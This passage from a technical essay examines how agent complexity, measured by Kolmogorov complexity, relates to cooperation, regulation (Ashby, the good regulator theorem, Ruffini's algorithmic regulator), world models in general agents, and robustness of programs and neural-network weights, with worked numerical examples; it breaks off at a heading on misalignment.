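Players can keep a threat only if they also use its states in normal play. For example, they can take turns defecting while the other cooperates, which gives each an average payoff of 1. If one player refuses to cooperate when its turn comes, the other stays in its defecting state until the first player cooperates. Neither player can drop its defecting state, because both players defect in every cycle. Rubinstein compares unused threats to institutions and abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

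A player in Rubinstein's model would give up a threat that is never used, however little the player values simplicity. If opponents sometimes defected by mistake, the player would use the punishment state and might find it worth keeping. Rubinstein calls the number of states a naive measure of complexity.

### When it helps to be predictable

In matching pennies, anything an opponent can predict about an agent can only hurt the agent. The prisoner's dilemma is different because both players can gain. With Rubinstein's payoffs, an opponent who knows that the agent copies the opponent's last move does best in a long game by cooperating, which earns both players 2 per round. An opponent who knows that the agent always cooperates does best by defecting, which earns the opponent 3 per round and the agent −1. Both agents are very simple and equally easy to predict, but only the one that always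 cooperates is easy to exploit.

An agent's commitment is credible only if the opponent knows what the agent would do after a defection. The opponent could find this out by defecting as a test or by reading the agent's code, but not by watching the agent cooperate. Reading the code works well for a two-state automaton, because the opponent can check both states and every transition. It would be much harder for a network with a billion weights. A simple agent can therefore make commitments that a complex one might struggle to prove.

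The opponent must also trust that the agent will run that code and won't change it later. In Rubinstein's model, the opponent can't rely on this, because the agent would drop an unused threat as soon as it could.

An agent that shows its code to win an opponent's trust also makes itself easier to exploit in games like matching pennies. To avoid this, it can publish its whole program but keep its coin tosses private. Opponents can then verify how it punishes defection, but can't predict its moves in matching pennies.

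### Agents that resemble each other

An agent with high K can still be easy to predict for an observer with similar code. Suppose the agent's program is 10,000 incompressible bits long, and the observer can describe it in 20 bits as "the same program as mine". If the observer gives this description a weight of 2^(−20), it makes at most 20 mistakes when predicting a copy of itself, instead of up to 10,000. The bound depends on the conditional complexity of the agent given the observer's code.

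*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of similarity into an agent's beliefs. AIXI has a prior over environments and treats its own policy as separate from them. The paper's agent instead has a prior over "universes" that each include the agent and its surroundings, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between two agents by how well their programs compress together, which corresponds to their mutual algorithmic information. Suppose an agent has a 10,000-bit program. If its environment contains another agent with an unrelated program of the same length, describing both programs takes about 20,000 bits. If the environment contains a copy of the agent instead, describing both takes about 10,020 bits. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives far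 more weight to the universe with the copy than to a universe with any particular unrelated agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information.

The agent need not expect to meet copies of itself, because the many possible 10,000-bit programs can together have much more weight than the copy. With a 20-bit description, the copy might start with only about a millionth of the total weight. That is still far more than the 2^(−10,000) it would have if the agent ignored its own code, and a few dozen well-predicted actions could make it the leading hypothesis.

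The agent's own choices then become evidence about what others will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Causal decision theory compares actions by their effects, and since neither player's choice affects the other's, it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory compares actions by the outcomes they are evidence for. It recommends cooperating, because if the agent cooperates, its copy almost certainly does too.

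Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player isn't an exact copy of the agent. Suppose the agent thinks that, whichever choice it makes, the other player will make the same one with probability p. With Rubinstein's payoffs, the expected value of cooperating is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and that of defecting is 3(1 − p). Cooperating is better if p is more than 2/3.

Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential approach, partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible and partly because today's AI models also predict using conditional probabilities. Supporters of causal decision theory would reply that the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's, so defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does. Joint compressibility can explain why the agent expects the other player to behave similarly, but it doesn't settle which theory is right.

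Two agents that predict each other also face a circular problem. To learn to predict accurately, each needs a list of hypotheses that includes the other's policy, a condition called a "grain of truth". But each agent's policy depends on its own list. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's list, the second agent's policy may change. We then have to add that new policy to the first agent's list, which may change the first agent's policy too. AIXI can't solve this by considering every computable environment, because AIXI isn't computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI isn't on its list.

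Earlier researchers solved the problem for agents like AIXI with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that include themselves in their predictions. They also prove that, as an alternative to the oracle, there is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use it. Agents built on this predictor can predict each other consistently.

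If the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. This allows cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma but doesn't guarantee it in other games. An agent that overestimates its similarity to others may cooperate with one that defects. The ideal agents can't run on real computers, but Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in AI agents that are instances of the same base model.

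## How much must an agent know about its surroundings to withstand disturbance?

An agent can withstand many disturbances while knowing very little about them. A thermostat keeps a room warm in most weather with a one-line rule. An agent needs detailed knowledge when different disturbances require different responses, no short rule matches responses to disturbances, and there is no time to find the right response by trial and error. Several theorems seem to prove the stronger claim that any good controller, or any capable agent, must contain a model of its world. How much they prove depends on what counts as a model and on how many tasks the agent must perform.

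### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. His law of requisite variety, published in 1956, relates the number of disturbances a regulator faces to the number of responses it needs.

Suppose a dial has nine positions, and each disturbance turns it forward from zero by between 0 and 8 places. A regulator sees the disturbance and can turn the dial back by 0, 3 or 6 places. If it chooses well, the dial always ends up at 0, 1 or 2. No regulator with three responses can do better. Under any one response, different disturbances leave the dial in different positions, so at most three disturbances can lead to the same final position, one for each response. Nine disturbances therefore lead to at least three final positions. In general,

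number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

To keep the dial at zero, the regulator needs nine responses. In Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety".

The law concerns the number of responses a regulator needs, not the length of its program. A regulator that needs a different response to each disturbance can still follow a short rule, such as "Turn the dial back as far as it went forward," which works even on a dial with a million positions. But suppose a machine can develop 1,000 different faults, each with its own repair, and no pattern links the repairs to the faults. The regulator then needs a table of the right repairs, which takes about 8,530 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to match repairs to faults.

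The law also assumes that different disturbances have different effects if the regulator does nothing. Thick insulation makes a cold night and a mild one feel much the same indoors, so the heating needs fewer settings.

In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) consider a regulator with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, each carrying one bit. They prove that the regulator can succeed only if information flows through it, provided that it can't predict the challenges, different challenges need different responses, and no other route leads from challenge to output. For example, if two challenges are equally likely and the regulator responds correctly 90% of the time, its responses must carry at least 0.53 bits about the challenge.

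This information is necessary but not sufficient. LuValle and colleagues construct two controllers that transmit exactly the same information, but one succeeds and the other fails. A heater that comes on only when the room is too hot responds to the temperature as reliably as a working one, but it makes the room hotter. LuValle and colleagues also note that effective regulation can rely on simple, highly compressible mechanisms.

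### The good regulator theorem

Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" describes a regulator that observes the system's state and chooses a response. The state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes without being unnecessarily complex.

The proof shows that such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Suppose outcome A occurs 60% of the time and outcome B 40%, and half of the B cases come from a state in which the regulator chooses at random between one response that leads to A and another that leads to B. If it always chose A in that state, the split would be 80 to 20, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never lets the same state lead to different outcomes. If two responses lead to the same outcome,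 the regulator doesn't need to choose between them at random and can always use one.

The "model" in the title is just this mapping from states to responses. It need not contain any information about the system. If shutting a valve gives the same outcome in every state, then "always shut the valve" is a good regulator, even though its response is the same in every state. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the mathematical result "pretty neat" but leaves aside what counts as a model.

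"Good" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that outcomes have low entropy. A commenter on the forum post *fixing the good regulator theorem* objects that the paper switches from good outcomes to entropy. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly −10 °C counts as good by this definition because the temperature has the lowest possible entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that "unnecessary complexity" only means unnecessary randomness. A table with a million arbitrary entries therefore counts as no more complex than a one-line rule, and the theorem does not constrain the Kolmogorov complexity of regulators.

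In John Wentworth's repair of the theorem, the regulator must store what it has observed before it learns which task it will face. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, its memory must preserve everything the observations imply about the probabilities of the system's states. Preparing for many tasks therefore requires a model of the system, even though succeeding at a single task did not.

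Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. Under this principle, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, even when the details of the system vary a little, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. The copy can be as small as one stored number. Suppose a draught removes 2 kilowatts of heat from a room, and the heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree the room is too cold. The room then settles 2 degrees below the target. If the controller instead keeps raising the heater's output while the room is too cold, the output settles only when the room reaches the target. The controller's running total is then 2 kilowatts, which matches the draught. This total is the whole internal model, and it works for any constant draught that the heater can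 match.

Artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. Because the observer supplies the interpretation, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent's own program is long or contains a separate model.

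### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

*The Algorithmic Regulator* restates the idea in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs that exchange symbols for N steps, during which the world produces a readout of N bits, such as a record of a room's temperature. Let x be the readout with the regulator switched on, and y the readout with a null regulator that always sends 0. The regulator's score is the gap

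Δ = K(y) − K(x).

A regulator is good if Δ is positive, meaning it makes the readout simpler. A working thermostat turns an irregular temperature record into a regular cycle within a narrow band. Since K is uncomputable, Ruffini suggests estimating Δ by compressing both records with the same program. Like entropy, this score can make a bad outcome look good, because a constant error of 30 degrees compresses as well as no error.

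For Ruffini, any positive mutual algorithmic information I(W : R) counts as a model of the world. The main theorem concerns the probability of a particular pair of programs given the readout x, starting from a universal prior. For some constant C,

P(W, R given x) ≤ C × 2^(I(W : R) − Δ).

The proof has three steps. The prior gives the pair a weight of about 2^(−K(W, R)) and the readout a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so the pair's probability given the readout is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). By the definition of mutual information, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − I(W : R). Finally, anyone who has W can calculate y by running W with the null regulator, so K(W) is at least K(y) minus a constant. Putting these together gives an exponent of at most

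I(W : R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant.

Ruffini gets the simpler bound by dropping K(R), which is never negative. On this reading, the pair's probability halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ. Ruffini concludes that the chance of a shortfall of k bits or more is at most a constant times 2^(−k), so a regulator with a large Δ almost certainly contains a lot of information about its world.

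### A regulator that knows almost nothing

Dropping K(R) changes what the bound appears to show. A regulator can't share more information with the world than it contains, so I(W : R) is at most about K(R). In the sharper bound, the shared information can therefore at most cancel the penalty for the regulator's own length.

Two worlds each print 1,000 bits of incompressible noise when the regulator sends only zeros. In the first, the readout is 0 whenever the regulator sends a 1, so a regulator can remove the noise by always sending 1. In the second, sending a 1 flips the noise bit, so the regulator must store the noise and send a 1 exactly when the noise bit is 1. Both regulators produce a readout of 1,000 zeros. Ruffini's programs receive N as an input that doesn't count toward their length, so this readout has low complexity. If its complexity is 10 bits, Δ is 990 in both worlds.

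| Regulator | K(R) | Shared bits | Exponent in the simple bound | Exponent in the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends 1 | 20 | 0 | −990 | −1,010 |
| Stores the noise and cancels it | 1,020 | 1,000 | 10 | −1,010 |

The simple bound seems to favour the regulator with the model by 1,000 bits. The sharper bound treats the two alike.

The actual probabilities are also about equal. Suppose each world needs 100 bits of code besides its noise. Each pair of programs then has a joint complexity of 1,120 bits, because the second pair stores the noise only once. Each pair has a probability of about 2^(10 − 1,120), or 2^(−1,110), given the readout. So the readout gives no reason to prefer the regulator that contains a model.

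This example also contradicts the claim about shortfalls. Each of the 2^1,000 possible noise strings gives a different version of the first world, and almost all of the strings are incompressible. Together, these worlds, paired with the regulator that always sends 1, have a probability of about 2^(−110). Taking the complexity of y into account can only raise this figure, since nearly all of these pairs have a complex y. But the regulator shares at most 20 bits with any of the worlds, a shortfall of at least 970 bits, so under the claim their probability is at most a constant times 2^(−970). With a readout of a million bits, the true probability would still be about 2^(−110), while the claimed limit would be below 2^(−999,000) times the same constant, so no fixed constant can make the claim true.

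The bound for a single pair is correct. The error is in extending it to a whole class of pairs, because an enormous number of very improbable pairs can together be fairly probable.

Everyday regulators work like this too. A window rattles unpredictably in the wind until someone latches it. The latch greatly simplifies the record of the window's movements, but it contains almost no information about the wind.

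Ruffini's appendix describes a similar world, which prints zeros if the regulator begins with enough zeros, and noise otherwise. But the null regulator also sends zeros, so both readouts are simple and Δ is zero. Ruffini accepts that a single run can't prove that the regulator and the world share information, and offers the probabilistic theorem as the answer. The regulator that always sends 1 shows that this theorem has the same weakness.

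A defender could reply that even this regulator has a model, since it has built into it the fact that a 1 silences the noise. Ruffini similarly says that a thermostat contains "a very compressed model" of the room. *A Gentle Introduction to the Algorithmic Agent and Kolmogorov Theory* also counts a thermostat as an agent, whose model has only two states, cold and OK. On that definition, we can accept the paper's claim that "modeling is not optional", but the model may be only a few bits long, however large Δ is.

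Later work hasn't settled the question. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that whatever keeps a pattern stable must carry a model of its world. LuValle and colleagues describe Ruffini's framework as closely related to their own but focus on how disturbances spread between an agent and its environment.

### When a large gap does imply a model

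The theorem's conclusion does hold for some worlds. Suppose we can compute the unregulated readout y from the regulator's program R and the regulated readout x, as in the world where the regulator flips the noise bits. Then K(y | R) is at most K(x) plus a constant, so knowing the regulator shortens the description of y by at least Δ = K(y) − K(x) bits, up to that constant. Since we can also compute y from the world's program, the regulator must share at least Δ bits with the world, apart from a constant and logarithmic terms. This argument needs no prior over programs.

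Ruffini proves two similar results. If we can work out the regulator's program from the world's program and x, a complex regulator can produce a simple readout only if it shares most of its bits with the world. If each possible sequence of regulator outputs leads to a different readout, a regulator that sends random bits has at most a 2^(1 − Δ) chance of simplifying an N-bit readout to N − Δ bits. Neither result applies when the regulator sends 1s in our first world, because we can't learn anything about the noise from a readout of zeros there.

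A regulator that can sense the disturbance also needs less stored information. Noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone to measure the sound around them, then play its opposite. The same short program works for any noise, because the microphone supplies the information about the noise. In Ruffini's set-up, the regulator receives only the readout, so it can't use this method.

Ruffini recommends that experiments compare a regulator with controls, such as one that always sends 0 and one that sends random symbols. We could also include other very short regulators. If one of these simple regulators achieves the same gap as a complicated controller, the gap isn't evidence that the controller contains a detailed model.

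### Agents that can achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well at a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can react to what it senses without representing it internally. The proof shows that his account is incomplete for such general agents.

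Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions.

A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's internal workings or training.

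We can extract the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, but we don't know this figure. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and achieve either at most k openings or more than k. Its first action must show which result it is aiming for. When k is 69, the chance of more than 69 openings is 55%, so a perfect robot chooses that. When k is 70, the chance of at most 70 openings is 54%, so it switches. We can infer from the switch at 70 that the door opens about 70% of the time.

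Even if the robot has a failure rate of 30%, our estimate is off by at most about one percentage point. The robot could choose wrongly when k is 69 or 70, because the two chances are nearly equal, but not when k is 68 or 71, because the worse result would then have less than 70% of the better one's chance.

For a transition with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted model is at most

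√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The next table gives this limit in percentage points for a transition with a probability of 70%.

| Goal depth | No failures | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 64.8 |
| 101 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 20.5 |
| 10,001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must have an accurate model if it meets this standard for very deep goals. In experiments, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to reach deeper goals. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that seriously violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

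By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that we can't derive any useful limits on these probabilities from an agent that only pursues immediate results, even if it is perfect. To open a door on the next step, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The theorem also guarantees little about an agent's knowledge of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, a perfect agent's model at depth 101 could be wrong by up to 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without knowing whether a rare disturbance is possible, even though surviving one may matter most.

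A fixed program extracts the model from the policy, so the policy's K is at least that of the extracted model, minus a constant. An agent therefore has to be complex only if its environment is. Suppose a building has 10,000 doors, and each opens either 30% or 70% of the time, with no pattern. If an agent performs well enough that we can tell the two kinds apart from its policy, that policy must have a complexity of about 10,000 bits or more. If instead every third door opens 30% of the time and the rest 70%, a few extra bits are enough to describe the pattern.

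The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans, so Brooks could still be right about how the agent works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to calculate a model.

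### Robustness to changed conditions

Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved a related theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). In their setting, the agent makes a decision that affects its payoff but not the rest of the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable. If the agent adapts well to a large enough set of such changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which describes what causes what. If the agent adapts perfectly, the model is exact.

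Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and gets a point for taking one on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry day. A barometer helps it predict rain. If someone sets the barometer by hand, the reading no longer helps predict the weather. An agent that keeps following the barometer will do badly. One that ignores the reading after this change behaves as if it knows that barometers don't cause rain.

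We can also work out probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we make it rain with probability q by seeding the clouds, and otherwise leave the weather alone. If a perfect agent that can't see the barometer starts taking an umbrella when q reaches 20%, the total chance of rain at that point must be 50%. The remaining 30 percentage points come from the 80% of days when we do nothing, so the natural chance of rain is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

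The theorem assumes that no single decision is best under every change. Without this assumption, an agent could be perfectly robust while knowing nothing about its surroundings. If an umbrella were no trouble to carry and helped only in the rain, always taking it would be an ideal policy in any climate, and we could learn nothing about the weather from it. The regulator that always sends 1 succeeds for the same reason.

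### When is a simple rule enough?

A simple rule is enough when one response suits every disturbance, or when the agent can sense what has gone wrong and calculate the right response with a short program. When neither is true, an agent can often make up for missing knowledge by taking more time.

A short program can fix the machine with 1,000 faults and 1,000 unrelated repairs by trying one repair after another, which takes about 500 attempts on average. Ashby built the homeostat on this principle in the 1940s. Whenever its variables went outside their limits, it changed its own settings at random until it found settings that kept the variables stable.

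Trial and error works only if the agent survives its mistakes. If the machine is ruined after ten failed attempts, trying the 1,000 repairs in turn fixes a new fault only about 1% of the time. The agent then needs stored knowledge, but less than the full 8,530-bit table. It could divide the repairs into 100 groups of ten and store which group contains the repair for each fault. This takes about 6,350 bits, and the agent never needs more than ten attempts.

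If the agent has time to search at first, it can also build the table itself by remembering each repair that works. Its original program stays short while its memory grows to the full 8,530 bits. An agent's complexity can therefore come from its experience, as with the simple learners that Legg's bound allows.

Stored knowledge is useful only while the world stays the same. If someone rewires the machine so that the repairs match the faults in a new random order, on average only one of the 1,000 entries in the old table will still be right. An agent that goes back to searching can still fix every fault, provided the machine survives the failed attempts.

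## Do simple agents hold up better when their own code or weights are changed?

Disturbances can also affect the agent itself. A memory fault may flip a bit of its code, a designer may state its goal wrongly, or further training may shift its weights. The shortest possible program holds up badly under such changes because almost every bit of it matters. A neural network whose weights can be stated in few bits holds up well because small errors in those weights do little harm. We can infer little from this about the Kolmogorov complexity of the network's policy.

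### A shortest program has no redundancy

Suppose a program needs all of its 100 bits, and each bit independently has a 1% chance of flipping. The program survives intact 37% of the time. If we instead store three copies of each bit and use the majority value, a bit is lost only if at least two of its copies flip, which happens about three times in 10,000. All 100 bits then survive 97% of the time. Adding the copies barely raises the program's K, so K doesn't predict which version is more fragile.

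*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* contains a theorem that the number of shortest programs for any object is at most a constant, which is the same for every object. If flipping one bit of a shortest program leaves its output unchanged, the altered program is also a shortest program, because it has the same length. So the number of harmless single-bit flips is less than the constant, however long the program is. If the constant were 50, at most 49 single-bit flips would be harmless, whether the program had 1,000 bits or a million.

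A little slack changes this quickly. The same theorem gives the number of n-bit programs that output x:

log(number of programs) = n − K(x, n), up to a constant.

If a program is 30 bits longer than the shortest one with the same output, and specifying its length takes 10 bits once we know the shortest program, then about 2²⁰ programs of that length (roughly a million) have that output. Some changes to the program therefore leave its output the same, though they may require flipping more than one bit.

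Many random changes to ordinary software do no detectable harm. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that more than 30% of random changes to 22 programs, 14 of them in production use, left the program passing all its tests. This held for source code and machine-level instructions, and in several programming languages. The true share of harmless changes may be lower, because a program can pass its tests and still behave differently in untested cases, although the thoroughness of the tests made only a limited difference.

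Evolved programs show the same pattern. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* compares simple and complex self-copying programs. Selection favoured only fast copying in the simple programs, while the complex ones also gained copying speed by performing mathematical operations. After millions of mutations, the complex programs were more robust, possibly because selection for speed alone removes spare code, since shorter programs take less time to copy.

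Simplicity can still protect a system if few of its parts do any work, because a random change will probably hit an idle part. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (2017), which measures the robustness of evolved digital circuits, distinguishes these simple solutions from ones that buffer damage through redundancy. A shortest program has no idle parts, so its simplicity doesn't protect it in this way.

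### How a mistake in a short goal spreads

When a few bits determine many actions, an error in those bits can change all the actions. For the robot in a maze of a million squares, a table of moves takes two million bits, and a program containing the goal and a planner takes about 1,000. Flipping one bit in the table changes the move in one square, while flipping one bit of the exit position stored in the program sends the robot to the wrong place from every square.

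But the short program is also much less likely to be changed, because it has far fewer bits. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping and a typical route passes through 1,000 squares.

| | Table of moves | Goal and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of any damage | 86% | 0.1% |
| What one flipped bit can ruin | Routes through one square | Every route |
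| Average share of routes lost | At most 0.2% | At most 0.1% |

The table and the program lose a similar number of routes on average. The table will almost certainly lose a few, while the program will almost certainly lose none but has a small chance of losing all of them. Someone who must avoid a total failure may prefer the table.

Protecting the short program also takes little memory. Three copies take 3,000 bits and reduce the chance of failure to about three in a billion, provided that the voting code stays intact. Adding two more copies of the table takes another four million bits. With the same amount of memory, a simple agent can therefore have far more redundancy than a complex one.

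Copies don't protect against a designer's mistake, because every copy contains it. If the designer states the goal wrongly, the planner acts wrongly in every situation, including those nobody tested. The better the planner is, the more reliably it reaches the wrong goal. But a designer is more likely to find an error in 1,000 bits than in two million.

A compromise is to keep the short goal and add a list of fixed responses for situations it would handle badly. If the list prescribes the robot's move in 50 squares, each entry takes about 22 bits (20 for the square and 2 for the move), and the whole list takes about 1,100 bits. This more than doubles the program's length and helps only in situations the designer foresaw.

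### Why weights that tolerate noise need fewer bits

The case for simple agents is stronger for neural networks, because their weights are numbers that we can round. Suppose we train a network on n items and consider a single weight w, whose best value is w\*. Near that value, the average loss per item is approximately

lowest loss + ½h(w − w\*)²,

where h is the curvature. A large h means that the loss rises steeply as the weight moves away from its best value.

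To describe the weight, we round it to a grid with spacing δ. The squared rounding error averages δ²/12, so rounding adds about nhδ²/24 bits to the loss over all n items. If the weight can lie anywhere in a range of width R, naming its grid point takes log(R/δ) bits. As in any two-part code, we want to minimise the sum:

log(R/δ) + nhδ²/24.

Halving the spacing adds one bit to the first term and cuts the second to a quarter. The sum is smallest when δ is about 4.2/√(nh). The rounding then costs 0.72 bits, whatever the curvature, and the weight itself takes

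½ log(nh) + log R − 2.1 bits.

For a million items, a curvature of 1 and a weight between −1 and 1, this comes to 8.9 bits. If the curvature is 1/4, it is 7.9 bits. A minimum four times flatter therefore saves one bit per weight, or a million bits for a network with a million weights.

Disturbing the weight also raises the loss less at the flatter minimum. Random noise with standard deviation s raises the average loss by ½hs², where h is the curvature, so at a quarter of the curvature, twice as much noise causes the same rise in loss. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flat minima with short descriptions in 1997, and argued from this that networks at flat minima should do better on new data.

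### The same network can be flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that flatness depends on how we write the network down. Many networks use rectifiers, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we double the weights going into a rectifier and halve those coming out, the network computes the same function.

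Suppose a network has one weight on each side of a rectifier and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and a loss of zero. At (1, 1), the curvature is 1 for both weights. At (10, 0.1), it is 0.01 for the first weight and 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum as large as we like. They also prove that every minimum in these networks is infinitely flat if we measure flatness by the volume of the connected region with low loss.

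Part of the answer is already in the code for the weights. If we double a weight, we double both the spacing it tolerates and the range it needs, so log(R/δ) stays the same. The saving appears only if we forget to widen the range. Troiani and Murfet give the corresponding formula for models with d weights in which every direction has some curvature. On average, a Bayesian mixture needs more bits than the true source by at most about

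−log φ + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I,

where φ is the prior density at the true weights and det I combines the curvatures in all directions. If we rewrite the weights in other units, the first and last terms change by opposite amounts and the total stays the same.

The objection therefore shows that flatness alone is not a good measure of simplicity, but sharpness can still be harmful. If we add 0.01 to both weights, the loss rises to about 0.0002 at (1, 1) and to about 0.005 at (10, 0.1), which is 25 times as much. The two networks have the same policy, and so the same K for that policy, but the network at (10, 0.1) is much more fragile.

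### The learning coefficient

The formula above doesn't work for most neural networks, because changing several weights together can leave the function the network computes unchanged. The curvature in such a direction is zero, so det I is zero and its logarithm is infinite. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead uses the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

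*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. Its λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. For the loss w₁² + w₂², halving the error takes 1 bit. For w₁²w₂⁴, which stays near zero over a much larger area, it takes only a quarter of a bit. If the loss has some curvature in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights when some directions have no curvature.

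Rescaling doesn't affect λ. In our network with two weights, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because only the product of the weights matters. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of variables. λ therefore doesn't reflect the 25-fold difference in fragility. It describes how the loss scales as disturbances become very small, and two networks with the same λ can react very differently to noise of a given size.

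Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ ≈ n × (average loss after disturbance − loss before) / log n,

with losses and the logarithm in natural units. With 50,000 items and an average rise of 0.2, for example, the estimate is about 924. The disturbances are not blind noise, though, because the sampling method favours weights with low loss and pulls them back towards the starting point. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with larger steps, smaller batches of data or more momentum, its estimated λ fell and its accuracy on new images rose.

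The same number, λ, appears in code lengths. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that for models that include the true source and meet some technical conditions, a two-part code can encode n items in about λ log n more bits than the source's own code. The two-part code gives a distribution a short codeword if many weight settings approximately produce it. For a million items, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits. A network with a million weights would need about 10 million extra bits if every direction had some curvature, but only 100,000 if its λ were 5,000.

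Urdshals and colleagues then compressed language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a larger estimated λ generally tolerated less compression. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, this relationship was nearly linear over much of training. The result supports the estimates of λ, but some agreement is expected because both quantities measure how much the loss rises when the weights change.

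Troiani and Murfet connect λ to Solomonoff's prior M through the fixed program described earlier, which imitates Bayesian prediction for a given model. For independent data from a source that meets Watanabe's conditions, they prove that

−log M(data) ≤ total loss of the best weights + λ log n,

apart from a constant for describing the model and a term that grows more slowly than log n and can only lower the limit. A model with a small λ therefore guarantees that the data have a fairly high probability under the universal prior. The theorem gives only an upper limit on code length. The data may also have a far shorter program that has nothing to do with the network, so λ doesn't determine K.

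### Errors in programs

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) extend the learning coefficient from weights to code. They imagine a universal machine that sometimes misreads the program it is running. Each possible misreading has its own probability, and these probabilities serve as the weights. The errors are temporary because the machine rereads the program whenever it needs it.

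If a program gives the right outputs despite any combination of up to C errors, and d different kinds of error can occur, then

λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

With 30 kinds of error, the limit is 15 for a program that tolerates none, 7.5 for one that tolerates any single error, and 5 for one that tolerates any two. The result holds only for a restricted list of errors, because if the machine can misread its last instruction, no later step can correct that error.

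The theorem doesn't imply that storing every bit three times lowers λ. Three copies also triple the number of places where errors can occur, so the limit rises from 15 to 90/4, or 22.5, even if the voting never fails. Murfet and Troiani warn that adding error correction may or may not lower λ, depending on which errors we allow. A program can therefore be much harder to damage without becoming simpler in this sense.

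Their worked example is a six-rule machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They consider 30 kinds of error, six possible inputs and runs of two steps. Twenty-four of the errors never change the output when they occur once, with no other error. Two combinations of the other six also cancel out, so to second order the loss rises in only four of the 30 directions. Even a tiny machine can tolerate many kinds of error if nobody has made it as short as possible.

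Two programs with the same behaviour can have different learning coefficients, just as they can have different lengths.

### Narrow and general misalignment

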